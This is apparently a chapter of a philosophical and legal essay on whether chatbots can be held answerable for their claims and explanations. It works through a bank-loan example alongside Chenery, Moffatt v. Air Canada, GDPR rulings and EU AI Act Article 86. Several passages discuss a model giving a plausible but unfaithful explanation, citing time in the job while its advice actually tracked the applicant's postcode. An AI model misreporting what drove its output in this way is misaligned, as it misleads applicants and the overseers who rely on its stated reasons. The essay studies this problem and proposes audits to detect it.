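Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are proto-asserters. They compare a chatbot to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She seems to be telling us something, though she only partly understands her words, her listeners and the norms of conversation. They think the ability to assert develops gradually, like walking, and that chatbots have some parts of it, though not the same parts as a toddler. Green and Michel doubt that anyone can partly promise or partly assert. Sambrotta objects that models don't have even a partial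 grasp of the right norms.

Both sides of the dispute about whether answerability comes in degrees may be partly right. A commitment either binds someone or it doesn't, but the range of commitments a speaker can take on may grow. A boy can hold his six-year-old sister to her claim that she had the first turn yesterday, though no court would hold her to a contract. A model might likewise be answerable for a step in a calculation but not for a lending policy.

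### What would be bound?

So far "the model" has been ambiguous. It may refer to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. They may produce advice to refuse a loan in one conversation and advice to approve it on the same facts in another. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* points out that models can refer to things successfully and still produce "false or unstable propositions". If the weights were the speaker, they would often be committed to contradictory claims. Withdrawing a claim in a conversation would also leave the weights unchanged. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* describes a model that apologizes for giving Sydney as the capital of Australia but may make the same mistake when the conversation starts again.

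A single conversation is a better candidate. The earlier messages remain part of the input, so the model can compare a new claim with an old one and withdraw either. When Muhammad challenged Claude about AI companions, he treated its three answers as coming from one speaker, because companies present chatbots that way. But a reason for refusing one applicant has consequences for others, and the bank may well use a separate conversation for the man behind her in the queue. Unless somebody passes on the record of the first case, the model won't have it when it advises on the second.

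A consistent character may not be enough to make a model answerable for its reasons. Users may think they are talking to the same character in every conversation, such as an assistant with a name and a distinctive manner, and training may make that character fairly consistent. But an actor who plays a doctor isn't bound by the diagnoses in the script, and the fictional doctor can't be called to see a real patient. A developer can also keep the character's name while replacing the weights, and the new version may not stand by what the old one wrote.

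A more promising candidate is a system that combines the model with a lasting record of its claims and a procedure for applying that record to new cases. On Monday it could withdraw the claim about the four months, and on Tuesday apply what is left of the policy to the man in the queue. But such a system depends on other software and on the people who maintain it, so it would be hard to say how much of the answering the model itself was doing.

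### Memory, succession and sanctions

People can be bound by earlier claims they don't remember, so a model's lack of memory doesn't by itself show that it can't be. An officer who has forgotten a letter he wrote is still bound by it, and the applicant can show him a copy. Memory helps him object if the copy is a forgery, whereas a model with no access to its past conversations has to take the user's word for what it said. Human memory isn't a perfect safeguard either, since people have defended choosing photographs they hadn't chosen. A reliable log that both sides can consult would be a better safeguard, and it wouldn't have to be stored in the model.

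The record also has to affect what the model does next. Leighton distinguishes between norm-sensitive systems, which track norms and adjust when corrected, and norm-responsible agents, who also recognize that their claims are their own and that they are bound by them. In Leighton's view, current models are only norm-sensitive, and giving them memory doesn't change this if they retrieve old statements without treating them as binding. Leighton considers this a difference in kind, because being norm-responsible requires self-awareness.

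We can test part of this without deciding what self-awareness is. The bank could give the system Monday's record along with Tuesday's application, and see whether it applies the policy, points to a relevant difference between the applicants or openly abandons the policy. It could also have an employee urge the system, without good reason, to ignore the record. A system that consistently passed would be treating its earlier claims as binding, as far as any scorekeeper could tell. Leighton could say that it was still only adjusting its behaviour. But the branch manager looks at her loan officers' files, and doesn't check for self-awareness before she holds them to what they have written.

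An applicant may appeal months later, after the developer has retired the model. Banks have the same problem when staff leave, and they solve it by having a new officer take over the old files and defend or correct the decisions in them. A new model could inherit its predecessor's commitments in the same way, even if the old weights were gone, as long as someone had decided which model took over which files.

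Sanctions have to follow from a particular failure and affect what the speaker may do afterwards. A user closing the chat in disgust meets neither condition. The bank could do better by suspending the system from lending advice if it repeatedly broke its own stated policy. This would be unlike taking a faulty web form offline for repair if the system could contest the suspension, for instance by showing that the applicants in question really did differ, and the bank would lift it if the argument was sound. Butlin and Viebahn would still not count the suspension as a sanction unless it was bad for the system. But the applicant mainly needs people to rely less on the system's reasons when it breaks its commitments, and that doesn't depend on whether the suspension is bad for the system.

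For some claims, answerability within one conversation is enough. If a student challenges a step in a proof, the model can defend or replace it, and she may have no further use for the answer. But most reasons have later consequences. If a stranger at a station tells a traveller the wrong platform, they may never meet again, but if they did, the traveller could rightly complain to her. When a conversation with a model ends and nobody keeps a record, there may be nothing left to complain to.

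### Does treating a model as bound make it bound?

In Brandom's theory, people have commitments because they treat one another as having them. Sparrow and Flenady explain this with Brandom's example of a chess player, who may think she is good but has the status of a good player only if people she regards as good players agree. A sympathetic inferentialist can argue that models could likewise become answerable through how others treat them.

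Petruzella (2026) observes in *The Inconsistency Critique* that people already treat AI outputs as testimony in many areas. They assess whether the outputs are true, challenge them, accept corrections and cite them as sources. If being committed is a status that participants confer, and they are conferring it on models, it is hard to see what else a model would need in order to have it. Parents do something similar when they ask a toddler whether she is sure it was a dinosaur. They treat her as someone who can back up a claim before she fully can, and this probably helps her learn to do it. Belshaw, in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, relays a related defence of models by the philosopher Pete Wolfendale.

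Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that social practice determines who is committed to what, but argues that models have no standing in that practice. Being a participant means occupying a position in a practice of mutual assessment, and no behaviour can prove that a model does. When people talk with a model, only the people enforce standards of correctness and bear the consequences, and the model's output has only the standing they give it, however capable the model is.

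Fenoglio is right that fluent text doesn't prove that anyone is bound by it. But if standing depends on a position in a practice, people might be able to give a machine that position by changing the practice. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so. Fenoglio therefore disagrees with the sympathetic view mainly about whether the way people treat models already amounts to holding them to their claims.

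A model seems to be only partly answerable for its reasons. People challenge what a model tells them, but when its answer is wrong, they tend to look elsewhere, try again or blame the company. They rarely expect the model to put things right later. Brandom's theory also requires recognition to be mutual, so a participant must hold others to their claims. Fenoglio denies that models do this. Yet a model that points out that a payslip contradicts what an employee typed earlier acts as a scorekeeper, at least outwardly and for as long as the conversation lasts.

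Treating something as bound can also be an empty gesture, as when people plead with a printer, which can't keep or break its word. The loan model could fairly clearly keep its word by applying the same standard to the man in the queue or explaining why his case is different. Suppose the bank kept a record of the model's reasons, let applicants cite that record, and reopened a decision whenever the model withdrew the reason for it. An inferentialist would then have little ground for denying that the system as a whole was answerable for its explanations. Without such arrangements, an applicant who returns with her payslip a month later may be starting a new conversation with a model that has no record of having advised against her loan.

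## Who answers when an institution uses a model's explanation?

Institutions have long had to record their reasons and reopen decisions when those reasons fail, though doing either would be new for language models. American courts have held government agencies to their recorded reasons since the 1940s, and European law entitles people to an explanation of many automated decisions. In both cases the institution bears the duty, whatever software it used.

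### What an agency did and what it might have done

The American rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganize it. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved a reorganization in which the managers had to give up these shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, while other holders of the same shares received stock in the new company. The SEC said it was applying principles courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

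The justices found that courts had established no such principle. The SEC defended the order with a better argument, that its long experience with reorganizations had taught it how much control managers have over their timing. The justices agreed that the SEC had the power to act on such grounds. But it hadn't done so when it made the order, and they held that they must judge the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

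Courts are more lenient with one another. An appeal court will uphold a lower court's correct result even if the reasoning was wrong, because sending the case back would waste time. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated. The justices treated the SEC differently because Congress had entrusted it with judging what was fair to investors. A court that supplied the missing reason would be making that judgement in the SEC's place.

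Justice Black dissented, complaining that the Court was only making the SEC "use more words". Later events give him some support, since the SEC reconsidered and reached the same result with a new rationale, and the Court upheld that result in 1947 in a second *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. But this time the managers could challenge the ground on which the SEC had actually acted.

The Supreme Court's *DACA Decision* (2020) explains what an agency may do when its first explanation is inadequate. In 2017, the acting secretary of homeland security ended a programme that gave about 700,000 immigrants temporary protection from deportation. Her only stated reason was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, her successor defended the decision with additional policy reasons, which the Court refused to consider. An agency can explain its original reason more fully, but to rely on new reasons it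 must make a new decision and follow the required procedure again. Under this rule, a loan officer who loses the argument about the four months could cite the applicant's debts only by making a new decision on her application.

The government objected that this was a useless formality. The Court answered that people need a chance to respond promptly to an agency's reasons, and that late justifications force them to chase "a moving target". Fixing the grounds early also makes inconsistency easier to expose, because an official who records a ground when deciding doesn't yet know which later cases it will be compared with. A lawyer who chooses the ground after a lawsuit has begun can tailor it to that case.

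Lawyers call the excluded reasons "post hoc rationalizations" because they were given too late, not because they are insincere. The Court wrote that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". Courts disregard even sincere reasons that an agency gives too late, and they usually consider insincere ones that it recorded on time. The rule therefore makes agencies answerable for their stated reasons, whether or not they acted for those reasons.

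### A contrived reason

Courts occasionally ask that second question. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned the commerce secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting. Internal documents showed that he had begun trying to add the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director didn't know why he wanted it but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials first asked two offices that don't enforce the Voting Rights Act to request the question. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after the secretary personally contacted the attorney general.

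The Court concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back, because officials have to give genuine reasons that courts and the public can scrutinize. It didn't rule that the citizenship question was unlawful, and it had already found the secretary's choice reasonable on the evidence.

The exception is narrow. Under the same judgment, a court may not reject an agency's stated reason just because the agency also had unstated ones, and it may normally investigate what officials were thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. The justices also had an unusually full record, including more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Justice Thomas still objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity.

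### An officer who signs what the model wrote

These rules bind government agencies, not private banks, but they are a useful guide to the loan case. A separate US law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does entitle rejected applicants to specific reasons. Suppose the officer copies the model's sentence about the four months into a refusal letter and signs it. The four months are now the bank's stated reason, and the bank has to defend it. They are also the officer's own reason if he has thought about them and is deciding on that basis. Even then, something else may have driven the model's advice.

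If the lender were a public agency, the *Chenery* rule would probably not exclude the model's explanation. The model may have written it after settling on its advice, but the officer had it before he decided, so it would count as a reason given at the time. *Department of Commerce* might apply if the officer had already decided to refuse and asked the model for the best available grounds, since he would be using the model as the secretary used his policy director. But that case concerns officials who contrive their reasons, so it gives an applicant little protection when an officer honestly believes and relies on an unfaithful explanation.

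Before the officer is entitled to give the reason, he needs to confirm the applicant's start date from a payslip or her employer, because the model may have misread the file. He also needs to know that the bank treats four months as too short, and that he would refuse other applicants on the same ground. Finally, he has to read the rest of the file, because an explanation that supports refusal may omit a guarantor or substantial savings.

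These checks support the four months as a ground for refusing the loan, but they don't yet support the claim that the bank refused her for that reason. If he would have approved the loan had the model advised it, whatever led to the model's advice also led to the bank's decision.

The officer can't discover this from one file. Suppose two applicants have each been in their jobs for four months but live on opposite sides of the river. The model recommends refusing one because of her short time in the job and approving the other because of his steady salary. The officer finds both explanations sensible and signs both letters. Each letter looks fine alone, but the bank may now be lending by postcode, and the officer may sincerely deny that he considered anyone's address.

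The bank therefore has to compare decisions across files and rerun applications with the address changed, since an officer with a queue of applicants doesn't have the time and probably doesn't have the access. The bank could also have the officer record his own view of a file before he sees the model's advice. If he then changes his mind, the bank has at least some evidence that the advice made a difference.

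### When nobody checks the text first

Many companies let a chatbot write to customers directly, so no employee adopts its words before a customer relies on them. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, arose this way. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot had linked to another page on the airline's website, which stated that the reduction wasn't available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

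Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. A customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

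*Moffatt* shows that a company can be held liable for words that nobody there wrote or approved, without anyone deciding whether a chatbot can make assertions. But the company only had to compensate a customer who had relied on a false statement, and didn't have to offer later passengers the terms the chatbot had described. Anyone could also check the chatbot's statement against the actual refund policy, whereas a false explanation of a loan refusal is much harder to detect. And *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts.

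### The procedure actually applied

European law deals more directly with explanations. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, she can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A loan decision can fall under these rules even if an officer signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

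In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and supplied a score that indicated *very good* credit, which didn't match the decision to refuse her.

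The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her, the company had to explain how it had reached the real one. A plausible but unfaithful explanation fails this standard. If a bank cited the four months but the decision was based on the postcode, the bank would be describing a principle that the system hadn't applied.

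A bank probably couldn't fulfil its duty by sending the applicant a long chain of thought either, even a faithful one, because the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Wachter and colleagues had proposed explanations of this kind in 2017, and the bank employee's postcode test would supply one. The bank could write, "We would have received the opposite recommendation if you had lived across the river."

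An applicant has a right to a true explanation, but it is less clear how she could tell that one was false. She may need someone with more access to establish this. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought Dun & Bradstreet should also disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check its account. The Court of Justice didn't include this in its answer. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

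### Article 86 and its starting date

The GDPR's right applies only to automated decisions, but Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, which in the loan case is the bank, not the company that built the model.

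Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, although amendments that took effect that July postponed the main requirements for many high-risk systems. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses for which companies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. But the postponement covers only three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, doesn't list Article 86 among its exceptions, so the general date applies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* likewise notes that the amendments don't change the dates of obligations they don't address.

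A bank might object that the provision classifying Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by referring to Annex III, which already lists creditworthiness assessment. Her reading seems better, because under the bank's reading Article 86 would have no effect for its first 16 months. But the text leaves the question open, and a court may have to decide it.

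Courts will probably decide that a plausible but unfaithful explanation doesn't satisfy Article 86, because the right would mean little if an explanation only had to sound reasonable. Article 86 makes this less explicit than the GDPR ruling does, since it doesn't include the phrase "actually applied". If the officer had examined the file and would have refused whatever the model advised, because of her four months in the job, he could truthfully give them as a main element of the decision. He would still have to explain the model's role, and it would be false to say that the model had assessed her time in the job if it had really responded to her address. If he had simply followed the model, its unfaithful explanation would misstate the main elements of the decision as well as the model's role.

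### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that self-explanations are valuable mainly for their "actionability", meaning that they help people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. They propose that models translate technical explanations into plain language, give decision-makers arguments to evaluate, and bring different perspectives into group discussions. In medicine, for example, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor.

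A bank could use a model in the same way. The model would list what favours the loan and what counts against it, without recommending anything, and the officer would decide and give his own reasons. He would have no recommendation to defer to, and he could check each item against the file. But the postcode could still influence which items the model included or how strongly it worded them, so the bank would also have to compare lists across applicants.

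Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so they don't offer actionability as a replacement for faithfulness. But they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments whose value doesn't depend on revealing how the model reached its conclusion. These two claims conflict unless we specify what the reader will do with the explanation. An officer weighing a file can use a good argument wherever it came from, provided he looks for what it omits, but an applicant who plans to reapply needs to know what led to the refusal.

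Their proposal is also untested. The paper is an opinion piece without experiments, though it suggests some, such as comparing the accuracy and quality of people's decisions with and without explanations. Such experiments would need to include cases where the model is wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were incorrect. An officer who works faster and feels more confident after reading the model's explanation may still be wrongly refusing people.
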